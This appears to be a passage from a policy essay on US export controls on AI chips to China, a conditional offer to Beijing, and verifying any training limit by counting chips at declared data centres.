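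In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety equals the lead divided by enmity. In the earlier case, controls raised the lead to 0.3 but also raised enmity to 0.75, so safety stayed at 0.4. If an open offer meant that enmity rose only to 0.6, safety would be 0.5 even if Beijing refused. These numbers are invented, and the gain depends on Beijing being less angry about controls that it had a chance to avoid.

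The third step matters because Chinese companies would otherwise buy as many chips as they could before the deadline, as the rush of applications for H200-class chips suggests. If this stockpiling cut the new lead to 0.25, safety would be about 0.42, barely higher than under unconditional controls.

Beijing might see the offer as a disguised demand. A US administration could write terms that it expected China to reject, then use the rejection to justify controls it wanted anyway. Beijing could join the framework and then delay every inspection, much as Kuo thinks it has used the summits. A fixed timetable of small, checkable steps would limit both tactics, though neither side could remove the suspicion entirely.

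US domestic policy is a more immediate obstacle. Washington can't credibly require Beijing to make Chinese developers test models and report incidents while American companies do so under a voluntary accord. Amodei's proposed laws would supply the domestic half of the framework, but they are still an outline, and the chip bills contain no conditional offer to China. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). A conditional offer would show whether Washington would give up any of that advantage to manage risks jointly.

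### Counting chips to check an agreement

Any limit on training would need a way to catch a country that broke it, and chips are easier to count than models. Inspectors would take the number of chips that factories had sold to each country, subtract those it had declared at registered data centres, and search for the rest. Random visits, like those in Belfield's proposal, would check whether the declared chips were there and what they were being used for.

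The more chips are unaccounted for, the more secret training a cheating party could do. About 13,000 H100s running without pause for three months can perform 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS formerly used to identify the most powerful models. Epoch AI estimates that China has between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled chips. The difference between those figures is about 100 times the number of chips needed for a run of that size. Even if the chips spent two-thirds of their time waiting for data, the difference would be enough for more than thirty such runs at once.

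The controls have mixed effects on inspection. Licence records and chip tracking would help inspectors, but the ban also created a smuggling trade whose customers hide their chips. The remote-access rule may also make inspection harder. Chips rented in Malaysia are among the easiest for outsiders to inspect of those Chinese developers use, because a foreign company operates them in a third country. If the developers move to domestic chips at home, outsiders will lose that access.

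Tracking features built into chips would also work inside China only with Chinese consent. In July 2025 Beijing's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "back doors" that would let outsiders locate or disable them. An agreement would have to offer China something similar in return, such as inspections of American data centres, which hold far more compute than Chinese ones. American companies and intelligence agencies would probably object as strongly as Beijing did.

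China's shift to domestic chips also weakens the method, because Nvidia and TSMC know how many American-designed chips they have made but have no records of China's own. By IDC's count, Chinese suppliers shipped more than 900,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. Many are much weaker than an H100, but inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records to know the total. While SMIC remains China's only mass producer of 7-nanometre-class processors, inspectors with access to its factories could count most of the new domestic supply. Each additional Chinese factory able to make these chips would be another place where production could be hidden.
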